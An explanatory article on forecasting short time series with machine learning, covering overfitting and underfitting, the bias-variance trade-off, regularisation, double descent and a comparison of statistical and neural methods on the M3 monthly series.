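# Machine-learning forecasting on short time series: overfitting, hybrid models and model choice

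## What makes a time series short, and how is a forecaster trained on it?

A time series is a record of one quantity at successive times, such as a shop's monthly sales or a city's daily mean temperature. Forecasting a series means estimating its later values from the earlier ones. Statisticians and econometricians long did this with formulas that have only a few parameters, which are numbers a computer adjusts to fit the formula to past data. Data scientists have since introduced machine-learning methods, which assume much less in advance about the shape of a pattern and so need more examples to learn it.

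A forecaster often has too few examples to train on. A company that launched a product four years ago has 48 monthly sales figures and must wait a month for the 49th.

Most forecasting methods share one form, which Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, write as

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = g(X_t, \theta)$$

Here $X_t$ is everything known at the forecast origin, time $t$, and the horizon $h$ is the number of steps ahead. Training the model $g$ means choosing its parameters $\theta$.

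### From a series to a table of windows

To train a machine-learning method, the forecaster needs many pairs of an input and a right answer. A single series supplies them if the forecaster slides a frame along it. Suppose the frame covers 13 months: the first 12 values, known as lags, are the input, and the 13th is the target. Each position of the frame gives one window. With 48 monthly values, some of the windows look like this:

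| Window | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | months 1–12 | month 13 |
| 2 | months 2–13 | month 14 |
| 24 | months 24–35 | month 36 |
| 36 | months 36–47 | month 48 |

A series of $N$ values with $q$ lags gives $N - q$ one-step windows, here 36. Holding out the last 12 months for testing leaves 36 values for training, which give only 24 windows. Half of the four years therefore supplies no training targets, because the months in the first year lack a complete history and the last year is the test set.

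The simplest model for these windows is an autoregression, a weighted sum of the lags plus a constant (the intercept):

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = c + \phi_1 y_t + \phi_2 y_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_{12} y_{t-11}$$

A linear model with 12 inputs and a constant has 13 parameters, which leaves fewer than two of the 24 training windows for each. A neural network with 12 inputs, 8 hidden units and one output (a 12-8-1 network) is tiny by machine-learning standards, but it has 113 parameters, nearly five per window. Each hidden unit has 12 weights and a constant, which makes 104 parameters, and the output unit adds 8 weights and a constant. Training will still return a set of weights, but many different sets fit the 24 windows equally well and give different forecasts for month 37.

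To forecast all of next year at once, the network needs training windows of 24 consecutive months, and the 36 training values contain only 13 of these. The 12 outputs also raise the parameter count to 212. The network can instead forecast one month ahead, use that forecast as an input for the next month, and so on. This keeps all 24 windows but carries each error into the next step.

### Why 24 windows are worth fewer than 24 examples

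Windows 1 and 2 share 11 of their 12 inputs, and the target of window 1 is the last input of window 2. In general, consecutive windows of length $L$, taken every $s$ steps, share $(L-s)/L$ of their values, which is 92% in the 48-month example. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) applies this rule to sensor recordings. The 36 training months have room for only two windows with no values in common.

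Overlapping windows still add some information. Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, measured how much for classifiers that recognise human activities from wearable sensors. Cutting the test recordings into windows with 75% overlap gave almost four times as many windows as cutting them end to end, but only 1.75 to 1.94 times as much information, judged by how far the variance of a comparison between two classifiers fell. These are test windows in a classification task, so the figures don't show how much information overlapping windows add when training a forecaster. Shi and colleagues also reject any universal correction, because the loss depends on the data and on the models' errors.

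Even without overlap, a run of observations can hold little information when each value closely resembles the one before. Gahtan and Bronstein (2025), in *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks*, use a standard approximation for a first-order autoregression, a series in which each value depends on its predecessor plus noise. If the correlation between neighbours is $\rho$, then

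$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx N\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

where $N_{\text{eff}}$, the effective sample size, is roughly the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. For 48 values it comes to 16 when $\rho$ is 0.5 and to about 5 when $\rho$ is 0.8. The worst-case guarantees that Gahtan and Bronstein derive for neural networks are harsher still. With 32 lags and $\rho$ at 0.8, some 18,000 windows shrink to about 230 nearly independent ones.

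Effective sample size is only a rough guide here, because the formula describes how precisely a series' mean can be estimated, whereas a forecaster also uses the correlation between neighbouring values to make predictions. When Gahtan and Bronstein compared series of equal effective sample size, stronger correlation sometimes went with a smaller gap between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data. When they compared series of equal raw length, stronger correlation went with a larger gap.

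### Statistical models and learners

ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, extends the weighted sum of lags shown above. "Integrated" means the model can work on the changes between values instead of the values themselves, which removes a trend. The moving-average part adds a weighted sum of recent forecast errors. In practice, ARIMA models tend to have only a few terms of each kind.

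Exponential smoothing, often abbreviated ETS, keeps a running estimate of a series' level and, where needed, its trend and seasonal pattern. Each new observation moves the estimate part of the way towards the new value. Smoothing parameters control how far it moves. The lecture slides *Exponential smoothing* use one parameter each for level, trend and season, and date the method to the 1950s and 1960s.

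The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same season one cycle earlier, so the forecast for next January is last January's value. It has no parameters. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* explains that it is the best possible forecast when each value equals the value one cycle earlier plus random noise. Hewamalage and colleagues want every seasonal comparison to include it, since a model's added complexity isn't justified if the model can't beat this forecast.

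Machine-learning methods, or learners, do not assume a fixed form. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) lists trees, kernels and neural networks among the ways to let a forecast depend nonlinearly on the past. A decision tree sorts windows by yes-or-no questions about their lags. Random forests average many such trees, and boosted trees add small ones in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Support vector regression compares a new window with stored training windows through a similarity function, the kernel, and ignores errors below a set tolerance. Among neural networks, the 12-8-1 design is the simplest. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) process the values one at a time and carry a memory forward, and transformers compute from each window how much weight to put on each part of the past.

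A residual is the observed value minus the model's forecast or fitted value. A fitted value is the one-step forecast for a month in the training data. The lecture slides *Evaluating forecast accuracy* caution that it is often not a true forecast, because the model's parameters are estimated from all the data, including that month. Training residuals therefore tend to be smaller than the errors of later forecasts. This matters for hybrid models, many of which train a learner on the residuals of a statistical model. Residuals are heteroscedastic when their variance changes over time, as when a firm's sales vary more after it has grown.

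A local model is fitted to one series, while a global model fits a single set of parameters to many series. With 12 lags as inputs, one product with 48 months of data supplies 36 one-step training windows, and a hundred such products supply 3,600. The global model still forecasts each product from that product's own lags.

### No fixed count makes a series short

Some textbooks give a minimum length for a time series, often 30 observations for ARIMA. The statistician Rob Hyndman, in Hyndsight's *Fitting models to short time series*, sees no justification for that figure. The number of observations a forecaster needs rises with the number of parameters and the amount of noise. Ordinary least squares requires more observations than parameters. Regularised methods, which penalise large weights, can be fitted with fewer, but a model that can be estimated may still forecast badly.

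Averaging removes noise slowly, so a noisy series needs more observations. If the noise doubles in standard deviation, a forecaster needs four times as many observations to estimate an average equally well. Seasonality also increases the number needed. According to Hyndman, a seasonal pattern of period $m$ usually uses up $m-1$ degrees of freedom, which is 11 for monthly data. In the 36 training months of the example, the estimate for January rests on three Januaries. The textbook chapter *Know your time series* gives a bare minimum of nine quarterly or 17 monthly observations for exponential smoothing with a seasonal part, and far more for a noisy series.

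Hyndman also tested how many parameters very short series can support. He ran an automatic ARIMA procedure on the 144 series with fewer than 20 observations from the M-competition, a 1982 forecasting contest. The procedure uses Akaike's information criterion, which rewards fit and penalizes each parameter. It chose no parameters for 32 series, one for 95, two for 15 and three for the remaining two. A 13-parameter autoregression therefore has far too many parameters for data like these.

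The same 48 months are thus more than enough for a seasonal naive forecast and workable for seasonal exponential smoothing, but few for the 12-lag autoregression and very few for the 113-parameter network. Linear models can also have too little data. Chen and Wang point out that an autoregression that forecasts $p$ series jointly from $L$ lags has $p^2L$ coefficients, so three monthly series with 12 lags need 108. A series is short when it has few observations relative to what the model must estimate at the required horizon. Series that forecasters call short often have between a few dozen and about 150 observations, although the length at which machine-learning models start to outperform simpler ones varies widely across experiments.

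### Scoring a forecast

Errors in units of sales can't be compared with errors in degrees, so forecasters divide by a benchmark. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}|y_t-\hat{y}_t|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}$$

The numerator is the average size of the error over $n$ test forecasts. The denominator is the average size of the error that a naive forecast makes inside the training data of length $T$. With $m=1$ the naive forecast repeats the last value, and with $m=12$ it is the seasonal naive forecast for monthly data. A MASE of 2 means that the test errors are about twice as large as the naive errors in training. Hewamalage and colleagues note that forecasting many steps ahead is harder than the one-step benchmark, so a score well above 1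 needn't mean the forecast failed. In the 48-month example, the seasonal denominator averages only 24 differences.

The choice of test months matters as much as the choice of score. A single split at month 36 is a fixed-origin test, which yields only one forecast for each step of the horizon. Svetunkov (2025) notes in *Rolling Origin* that an outlier or a sudden shift in level can then make a poor model score best. Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the test from successive dates, using only the data up to each date. The training data can grow with each new date or keep a fixed length. According to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), most practitioners prefer the growing version for short series because it uses the whole history.

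Four years of monthly data allow few forecast origins in a rolling evaluation. If each forecast covers 12 months and the first origin is month 24, there are 13 origins, from month 24 to month 36. At the first origin, the training data contain just 12 one-step windows. The 13 test years overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer than 13 independent trials.

Picking the test windows at random from all 36, as is routine elsewhere in machine learning, can make a forecaster look more accurate than it will be in real use. Suppose window 20, whose target is month 32, falls in the test set. Window 21 probably lands in the training set, with month 32 among its inputs and month 33 as its target. If window 19, whose target is month 31, is there too, a flexible learner can score well by interpolating between months 31 and 33. In real use, month 33 would not be available when forecasting month 32.

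Albelali and Ahmed (2025) measured the effect in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, using an LSTM and 1,462 daily temperatures, a much longer series than 48 months. After 50 passes through the training data, the root-mean-square error was 1.63 under a random 80/20 split and 1.78 when the test set came last in time, though part of that gap may come from the different test days. In a cleaner comparison, they cut the windows either before or after dividing the data into ten consecutive blocks, each used once as the test set. Cutting first made the error look up to 20.5% lower. With a single division in time order, the distortion mostly stayed under 5%. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* tested classifiers on randomly split sensor data. Spacing the windows 100 steps apart instead of 2 lowered precision by a median of 0.256, though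 it also shrank the training sets.

Random division has one legitimate use, K-fold cross-validation, which suits short series because every window serves for both training and testing. The forecaster divides the windows into K groups and tests on each in turn, training on the others. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed in *A note on the validity of cross-validation* that this works for purely autoregressive models, whose forecasts depend only on the lags in the window, provided that their errors are uncorrelated. The part of each target that the lags leave unexplained is then new noise. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore recommend K-fold over rolling-origin evaluation for short series, after a check for correlation in the residuals. If the model has missed part of the pattern, the residuals are correlated and cross-validation understates the true error. The result also covers only stationary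 series, whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, so it applies to sales that grow from year to year only after the forecaster has removed the trend.

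## Why do neural forecasters overfit or underfit when observations are few?

A forecaster overfits when it fits noise that will not recur, and it underfits when it misses a pattern that will. Both mistakes raise the error on future months. With few observations, the usual remedies for one tend to bring on the other, because a forecast's expected squared error has three parts:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \sigma^2$$

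The last term, $\sigma^2$, is the variance of the noise in the month ahead, which no method can remove. If history could run many times and a method were trained afresh on each run, its bias would be the gap between its average forecast and the ideal forecast, and its variance would be the scatter of its forecasts around that average. A shop owner's forecast of 100 sales every month, whatever the records show, has no variance and probably a large bias. The 12-8-1 network can fit many patterns, so its bias may be small, but its forecasts would differ widely from one run to the next.

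### What each parameter costs

Least squares chooses the parameters that minimise the squared errors on the training examples. Suppose a model of the right form has $k$ parameters and $n$ examples, and the noise in each example is independent with variance $\sigma^2$. In large samples the average squared errors are about

$$\text{training error} \approx \sigma^2\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right), \qquad \text{new error} \approx \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

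Each parameter lets the model fit, on average, $1/n$ of the total noise in the training targets. This lowers the training error, but next year's noise will be different, so the same adjustment adds error to the forecast.

With all 48 months of the running example, the 12-lag autoregression has 36 windows and 13 parameters, so $k/n$ is 0.36. Its training error is $0.64\sigma^2$, lower than a perfect forecaster could expect on new months. Its error on new months is $1.36\sigma^2$, more than twice the training error.

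The approximation understates the error when $k$ is a large share of $n$, because it assumes that new targets follow the same inputs as the training examples, whereas a real forecast starts from new inputs. For inputs drawn independently from a normal distribution, *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting* (Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo, 2026) gives the exact error added by estimation as $\sigma^2 k/(n-k-1)$. With 13 parameters and 36 windows, this is $0.59\sigma^2$ instead of $0.36\sigma^2$. Holding out the last year leaves 24 windows, which raises the added error to $1.3\sigma^2$ and the total error on new data to $2.3\sigma^2$. Lag windows overlap, so even the exact formula is only a guide here.

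The next table applies both rules to autoregressions trained on 36 months. Errors are in multiples of $\sigma^2$.

| Lags | Windows | Parameters | Training error | New error, large-sample rule | New error, exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24 | 13 | 0.46 | 1.54 | 2.30 |
| 6 | 30 | 7 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 33 | 4 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 35 | 2 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

These figures leave out bias. A three-lag model cannot use last January's sales to forecast next January's, so any variation the missing lags would have explained adds to its noise. Under the exact rule, the nine extra lags of the 12-lag model improve its forecasts overall only if they explain about as much variation as the noise contains. A toy shop's December peak is probably large enough for that, but a mild summer dip is not, even if it is real.

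### When leaving out a real effect pays

A first-order autoregression with a known mean of zero has one parameter, so it allows an exact comparison between keeping an effect and dropping it:

$$y_t = \phi\, y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

The variance of $y$ in this model is $\sigma^2/(1-\phi^2)$. A forecaster who sets $\phi$ to zero and always predicts the mean therefore adds $\phi^2\sigma^2/(1-\phi^2)$ to the expected squared error. A forecaster who estimates $\phi$ from $n$ examples gets a coefficient whose variance is about $(1-\phi^2)/n$. Multiplied by the variance of $y$, that adds about $\sigma^2/n$, whatever the value of $\phi$. The two costs are equal when

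$$\frac{\phi^2}{1-\phi^2} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad |\phi| = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}}$$

For $n = 36$ the break-even coefficient is 0.16. If the true coefficient is 0.1, ignoring it adds 1% of the noise variance to the expected squared forecast error, while estimating it adds 2.8%. Although the dependence between months is real, a forecaster with 36 observations does better to ignore it, while one with several hundred should model it. At a coefficient of 0.3, estimating is better because ignoring the dependence adds about 10%.

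In practice, nobody knows the true coefficient. With 36 examples, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.17, the same size as the threshold, so an estimate of 0.25 is compatible with true values on either side of the threshold. Hyndman's automatic ARIMA procedure, which usually chose at most one parameter for very short series, made this kind of trade-off.

### More weights than windows

The formulas above stop working when the parameters outnumber the examples. In the linear case, as Carriero and colleagues explain, infinitely many sets of coefficients then fit the training data perfectly, because $n$ examples can determine at most $n$ independent combinations of the coefficients. The 12-8-1 network has 113 weights and only 24 training windows. Near any perfect fit, its weights can move in at least 89 independent directions with almost no change in the training errors, but these moves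 can greatly change the forecasts for new inputs.

Larger designs have the same problem on longer series. Michael, Cucuringu and Howison (2023) note in *OFTER*, a paper on forecasting mid-sized financial data sets, that popular deep networks often have thousands of trainable parameters, which are hard to fit from limited observations.

The training procedure determines whatever the data don't. A network starts from random weights and often processes its windows in random order. Both depend on a random seed, the number that starts the computer's random generator, so two runs on identical data can produce different forecasts. *Measuring Time Series Forecast Stability for Demand Planning* (2025) isolates this effect by changing only the seed while keeping the data, forecast date and horizon fixed.

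The spread across seeds adds to the variance of the forecast, which has two sources:

$$\text{variance} = \text{variance from the data sample} + \text{average variance across seeds}$$

*Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (2025) reports how much a small transformer's error varied over five training runs on each of five benchmark data sets with long series. On ETTh1, about 14,400 hourly readings from an electricity transformer, the mean squared error at a horizon of 720 hours was 0.468 with a standard deviation of 0.013, nearly 3% of the mean. At 192 hours the standard deviation was only 0.001. These networks had thousands of training windows. A network with 24 has far less data to constrain its weights, so its error would probably vary more between runs, although these experiments don't measure that.

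### Early stopping needs data that a short series lacks

Training changes a network's weights in small steps, each of which lowers the error on a batch of windows. The network usually learns strong, regular patterns before it learns noise, so stopping training early enough can limit overfitting. In *Selective Learning for Deep Time Series Forecasting* (2025), a transformer's test error on ETTh1 began to rise after only three epochs, or passes through all the training windows.

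The standard way to choose when to stop training is to hold out a validation set, which is data not used to update the weights. Training ends when the validation error has not improved for a set number of epochs, called the patience. In the running example, holding out six months for validation cuts the training windows from 24 to 18 and removes the most recent ones. The model can then be retrained on all 24 windows for the chosen number of epochs, but that number is based on six noisy scores.

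Monitoring the training error instead requires no held-out data, but it doesn't reveal overfitting, because the error keeps falling while the network fits noise. With 113 weights and 24 windows, it can approach zero.

A third option is to fix the number of training steps in advance, which works only if the forecaster guesses well. In *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026), 1,000 steps beat 300 on all but the shortest hourly histories but did worse on most short histories at other frequencies.

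Stopping early can also leave a network undertrained. Assandri, Heshmati and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Double Descent for Time Series Forecasting*, raised the training limit for three transformers from 10 epochs to 1,000 and the early-stopping patience from 3 epochs to as many as 1,000. On exchange-rate data, the validation error of one model, Autoformer, rose from below 1 to over 2 by about epoch 100, then fell below its earlier minimum. Early stopping would have ended the run before the second fall. Across nine data sets, longer training improved the strongest of the three models, FEDformer, in about 62% of comparisons.

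The evidence for longer training is weaker than those figures suggest. Assandri and colleagues also stopped the learning rate, the size of each step, from shrinking after epoch 5, so part of the gain may come from larger steps. With longer training, Autoformer's test error on the exchange rates rose from 0.509 to 1.08 at a horizon of 336 days. The smallest data set had 966 weekly observations, so the results don't show whether a second fall in error occurs with a few dozen windows.

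### How the cures cause underfitting

Too few training steps leave the weights close to their random starting values. The network then produces a near-constant forecast or a blurred version of the seasonal pattern, and its training and test errors are both high. High training error is the usual symptom of underfitting, but it is hard to interpret on a short series because the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is unknown. A training error of $0.9\sigma^2$ is reasonable for a model with few parameters, as is $0.6\sigma^2$ for a 13-parameter model.

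Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero during training, so the network uses a large weight only if the data support it strongly. Its linear counterpart is ridge regression, which adds to the squared errors a penalty $z$ times the sum of the squared coefficients. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, measure what the penalty does by the effective degrees of freedom, roughly the number of parameters the model still uses:

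$$\text{EDF} = 1 + \sum_j \frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2+z}$$

The 1 is for the constant, which ridge regression does not penalise. Each $d_j^2$ is the variance of one weighted combination of the inputs, and the fraction is the share of that combination's fitted effect that remains after the penalty. A model with 1,000 inputs and a penalty of $10^9$ has an EDF of about 1, whereas an unpenalised model with 15 inputs has an EDF of 16.

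The fractions also show how weight decay causes underfitting. With $z = 1$, a direction of variance 4 keeps 80% of its effect and a direction of variance 0.1 keeps 9%. The penalty shrinks effects most where the inputs vary least, regardless of whether those effects matter for the forecast, so it can remove a small but dependable pattern and keep a large erratic one. With a very heavy penalty, only the constant remains and the forecast is the historical average, which for a strongly seasonal product is worse than repeating last year's value.

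Choosing the length of the input window involves the same conflict. With 36 months of training data, cutting the lags from 12 to 6 reduces the eight-unit network from 113 weights to 65 and raises the number of training windows from 24 to 30. But a six-month window holds no value from the same season last year. The network could infer the season from the shape of those six months if spring and autumn always looked different, but with noisy data it often can't. Sprangers and colleagues used a 13-week window for weekly series with a 52-week yearly cycle, and they give this as a reason to interpret their weekly results with caution.

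### Smaller models and shrinkage

A smaller model is the most direct response to a shortage of data, and the table of autoregressions shows what it saves. A simple model can still be nonlinear. Michael and colleagues use the generalised regression neural network, which has no weights to train. It forecasts with a weighted average of past outcomes, giving more weight to those whose preceding windows resemble the current one. Its only setting is a bandwidth that controls how fast the weight falls with distance. With a tiny bandwidth, the forecast copies the outcome of the most similar past window, which gives low bias and high variance. With a huge bandwidth, the forecast is the plain average of all past outcomes.

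Methods that compare the current window with past ones fail when the windows have many lags, because no past window is close to the current one. Michael and colleagues illustrate this with points scattered evenly in a cube of $d$ dimensions. A central cube whose sides are shorter by a factor of $1+\epsilon$ holds only a fraction $(1+\epsilon)^{-d}$ of the points. With 12 lags and $\epsilon$ of 0.1, that is 32%, so about two thirds of the points lie in a thin outer shell. They therefore compress the inputs first and weight each by how well it predicts the target. Linear models avoid this problem but miss nonlinear effects, such as a promotion that raises sales only when stock is high.

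Shrinkage offers something between keeping an effect and deleting it. In the one-parameter example, multiplying the estimated coefficient by

$$c = \frac{\phi^2}{\phi^2 + (1-\phi^2)/n}$$

gives the lowest expected error. At the break-even value of 0.16, $c$ is one half and the cost is half that of either keeping or dropping the coefficient. The formula needs the true $\phi$, however, so the forecaster has to choose the amount of shrinkage in some other way.

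Carriero and colleagues set the penalty equal to an estimate of the noise in the predictors, so they need no validation set. They forecast about 120 monthly US economic series, each from a summary of all the others, with models trained on the latest 120 months. Their penalised method had a lower squared error than ordinary least squares on the same summary for 92% of the series one month ahead, and for 99% six and twelve months ahead. But the root-mean-square error one month ahead fell by just 1% on average, and only about a third of the wins were statistically significant. The method also draws on other series, which a forecaster with a single sales record does not have.

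Choosing the penalty by validation is harder with very little data. Guo and colleagues forecast monthly US stock-market returns with models trained on the latest 12 months. At each date they fitted the model to 11 months for a range of penalties, kept the penalty that did best on the twelfth, and refitted on all 12. This procedure chose the largest penalty allowed in 48% of months, and the forecasts were slightly less accurate than the 12-month average. Stock returns may be unpredictable, in which case heavy shrinkage was right. But one noisy validation month isn't enough to distinguish a useless predictor from a useful one.

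### Removing trend and season first

Forecasters often subtract an estimated trend and seasonal pattern, train the model on the remainder, and add the two back to the forecast. This is nearly essential for trees on growing series, because a tree predicts averages of its training targets and so can't forecast above the highest of them. A network can extrapolate a trend, but it has to use some of its weights to do so.

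Removing the season still uses 12 parameters, one for each monthly average, and adding one autoregressive coefficient brings the total to 13, as many as in the 12-lag autoregression. The advantage is that the monthly averages use all 36 months, whereas the 12-lag model has only 24 windows. The learner fitted to the deseasonalized series no longer needs a 12-month window, so it can be much smaller.

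Removing seasonality with monthly averages before training goes wrong if the averages include the test months, because the training data then contain information from the future. It also goes wrong if the seasonal pattern is changing, since three Januaries are too few to show a drift. With so few years, each average also absorbs part of the noise in its own months, so the training values are smoother than later ones.

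### Averaging over seeds

A forecaster can train the same network with many seeds and average the forecasts. Averaging $m$ networks divides the variance due to the seed by $m$ but does not change the variance due to the data sample. *Measuring Time Series Forecast Stability for Demand Planning* reports that such averaging reduces the variation between runs. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) shows more generally that bagging, which trains many copies of a model on random resamples of the data and averages their predictions, can make any learner with bounded predictions seed-stable. This means that a change of seed is unlikely to move any prediction by more than a small amount.

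Averaging the forecasts of many networks makes them more stable but does not remove the errors the networks share. A hundred networks trained on the same 24 windows are all exposed to the same chance patterns, and they share the same bias if their input windows are all too short. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025), which fits 600 random features to 12 observations, reports that studies of very large models on very short samples usually average over several hundred random draws. Guo and colleagues averaged 100 draws, and their forecasts still did not beat the historical average.

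### Masking unreliable points

Noise and one-off events differ from month to month, but the usual training loss weights every month equally. *Selective Learning for Deep Time Series Forecasting* proposes leaving the least reliable points out of the loss. The method uses two masks and applies to any network that forecasts several steps at once.

The uncertainty mask relies on overlapping windows. When a network forecasts $F$ steps ahead, most months appear as a target in $F$ different windows, at a different distance each time. The algorithm stores the latest error for each appearance and computes their variance $\hat\sigma_t^2$. Assuming normal errors, it converts the variance into an entropy, a measure of unpredictability:

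$$\hat H_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e\,\hat\sigma_t^2)$$

After each epoch, it masks the $r_u$ per cent of months with the highest entropy. Since entropy rises with variance, the network's errors vary most in these months.

The anomaly mask uses a second, simpler forecaster, by default a linear model, trained beforehand on the same data. For each target the algorithm subtracts the simple model's absolute error from the network's:

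$$\hat S_t = |y_t - \hat y_t^{\text{network}}| - |y_t - \hat y_t^{\text{simple}}|$$

It then masks the $r_a$ per cent of points in each window with the smallest $\hat S_t$. When the simple model has learned a pattern that the network has not yet learned, $\hat S_t$ is large and the points stay in the loss. Both models have a large error on an outlier, so the difference is small and the point is masked. The rule also masks points that the network fits much better than the simple model does, which on noisy data may be a sign of memorising.

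Each training step computes the squared error only on the remaining points. The printed formula joins the two masks with a logical "or", which would keep any point that either mask keeps. But the paper's tests of one mask at a time make sense only if either mask alone can exclude a point.

The tests covered 192 combinations of six networks, eight benchmark data sets and four horizons, with results averaged over three runs. Masking lowered or matched the error in every combination. Mean squared error fell by an average of 37.4% for Informer, an early transformer prone to overfitting, and 15.6% for Crossformer. More recent designs improved less, by 8.4% for TimesNet, 6.5% for iTransformer, 4.3% for TimeMixer and about 3.5% for PatchTST. Masking points at random gave no benefit. On the ETTm2 data set, iTransformer's error was 0.273 without masks, 0.274 with random masks and 0.257 with the full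 method. Both masking rates need tuning, and the best values ranged from 10% for clean, regular data to an anomaly mask of 90% for exchange rates. The unmasked networks kept their original settings, so part of the gain may reflect the extra tuning.

The method can cause underfitting when it masks signal as if it were noise. On a noise-free artificial series made of a trend and regular cycles, a 10% uncertainty mask raised iTransformer's mean squared error from 0.0295 to 0.1569. The anomaly mask did almost no harm, because it changes during training, so a point masked in one epoch can return in the next. Either mask may hide rare extreme events, and the paper recommends further training after deployment where such events matter.

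The obstacles are greater for a series of 48 months, which is far shorter than the smallest benchmark's 966 weekly observations of seven variables. A network that forecasts one month ahead predicts each target month only once per epoch, so the variance used by the uncertainty mask is zero for every month and the mask cannot rank them. With a 12-month horizon, the network predicts months in the middle of the series more than once, but the 36 training months then supply only 13 windows, and months 13 and 36 still appear as targets just once. A 30% mask would remove about seven of the 24 target months. Because the targets include only two Decembers, an unusual but recurring December peak could easily look like an anomaly.

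### Can a very large network escape the problem?

In other fields, networks with far more weights than training examples forecast and classify well, although comparing the number of parameters with the number of examples seems to rule out such large networks. As researchers add parameters, the test error often rises to a peak where the number of parameters equals the number of examples and the model can just fit every point. The error then falls again as the model grows further, a pattern called double descent. The variance formula $\sigma^2k/(n-k-1)$ accounts for the rise towards the peak, since its denominator shrinks to zero as $k$ nears $n$. Beyond the peak, many perfect fits exist, and a common training rule leads to the one with the smallest weights. Adding parameters then lets the model spread the noise over many small weights. Statisticians call the overfitting benign if the test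 error falls to the noise level.

Double descent occurs in time series. Carriero and colleagues trained linear models on 399 months of US data to forecast inflation, real personal income, industrial production and unemployment. For all four, the error spiked near 399 parameters and then declined. Guo and colleagues also found the spike with training windows of 12, 60 and 120 months. If small networks behave like these linear models, cutting weights can increase the forecast error. A 12-2-1 network has 29 weights, close to the 24 windows of the running example, so it may be nearer the peak than the 113-weight version.

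Benign overfitting requires stricter conditions than double descent. The inputs must have a few strong directions that carry the signal and a large number of weak ones with similar variances, many more than there are observations. Noise can then spread across the weak directions. Twelve lags of one series have only 12 linear directions, so a network would have to create the rest through its nonlinear units. Carriero and colleagues found that even panels of 100 to 240 economic series over 260 to 800 periods were far from meeting these conditions. They met the conditions by adding thousands of artificial predictors, and proved that with enough of them the result is equivalent to a form of ridge regression. The benefit came from shrinkage, which a forecaster can apply directly.

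In an extreme test on short samples, Guo and colleagues expanded 15 economic predictors into 12,000 by taking sines and cosines of random combinations. They fitted these to 12 monthly stock returns at a time, rolling forward from 1931 to 2020. Kelly and colleagues had argued in 2024 that such complexity improves market forecasts. Without regularization, the model's squared error over the full period was about 1% higher than that of the 12-month average. Overfitting did little harm, but the model hardly used its inputs. The returns of a portfolio based on its forecasts had a 0.86 correlation with the returns of a portfolio based on the average. When Guo and colleagues replaced the predictors with blocks from randomly chosen dates, the model's investment performance was typically no worse.

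The harm was small because the forecast barely departs from the average when parameters far outnumber observations. If the inputs contain no signal, estimation adds a variance of about $\sigma^2/(\gamma-1)$, where $\gamma$ is the ratio of parameters to observations. At a ratio of 1,000, that is 0.1% of the noise variance. Staying so close to the average is a weakness when a signal exists. If the signal is spread evenly over all 12,000 directions, 12 observations recover about one part in 1,000 of it. For stock returns, where the average is hard to beat, a forecast that collapses to the average loses almost no accuracy. For monthly sales with a strong season, it would be less accurate than repeating last year's figures.

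## How many observations does machine learning need to beat simple statistical methods?

The error formulas above imply that a flexible learner should be less accurate than a simple method on a short series and may overtake it as data accumulate. They don't give the length at which this happens, and forecasters have argued about it since 2018. In one set of experiments, learners became more accurate than statistical methods somewhere beyond 144 observations. In others, statistical methods were still more accurate after almost 400 monthly values, and on some series after tens of thousands of readings.

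### The 2018 comparison on monthly series

*Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) compared eight statistical methods with ten machine-learning methods on 1,045 monthly series from M3, a forecasting contest whose results appeared in 2000. Each method trained on all but the last 18 months of a series, then forecast those months one month ahead. The better methods also forecast all 18 months from a single date.

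Most of the models used one to five lags, chosen by tenfold cross-validation after trend and seasonality were removed. The plain neural network had $2N+1$ hidden units for $N$ lags, so with five lags it had 11 hidden units and 78 weights. The average series had about 100 months of training data, which gives about 95 training windows at five lags.

The table gives results for ten of the 18 methods. Naive 2 repeats the last value after a seasonal adjustment. Theta is close to exponential smoothing with a steady drift. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or sMAPE, divides each error by the average of the actual value and the forecast. Fit error is the mean squared error on the training months, as a percentage of the squared mean of the series.

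| Method | Fit error | One-step sMAPE | One-step MASE | 18-month sMAPE | 18-month MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 2.30 | 7.12 | 0.47 | 11.26 | 0.92 |
| ARIMA | 2.59 | 7.19 | 0.47 | 11.28 | 0.89 |
| Theta | 2.36 | 7.23 | 0.48 | 10.89 | 0.90 |
| Naive 2 | 3.66 | 8.58 | 0.56 | 12.77 | 1.05 |
| Bayesian neural network | 2.11 | 8.17 | 0.53 | 12.09 | 0.93 |
| Plain neural network | 2.11 | 8.39 | 0.55 | 12.29 | 0.96 |
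| Support vector regression | 2.11 | 8.88 | 0.61 | – | – |
| Gaussian process | 2.09 | 9.14 | 0.62 | – | – |
| Regression tree | 1.74 | 10.28 | 0.74 | – | – |
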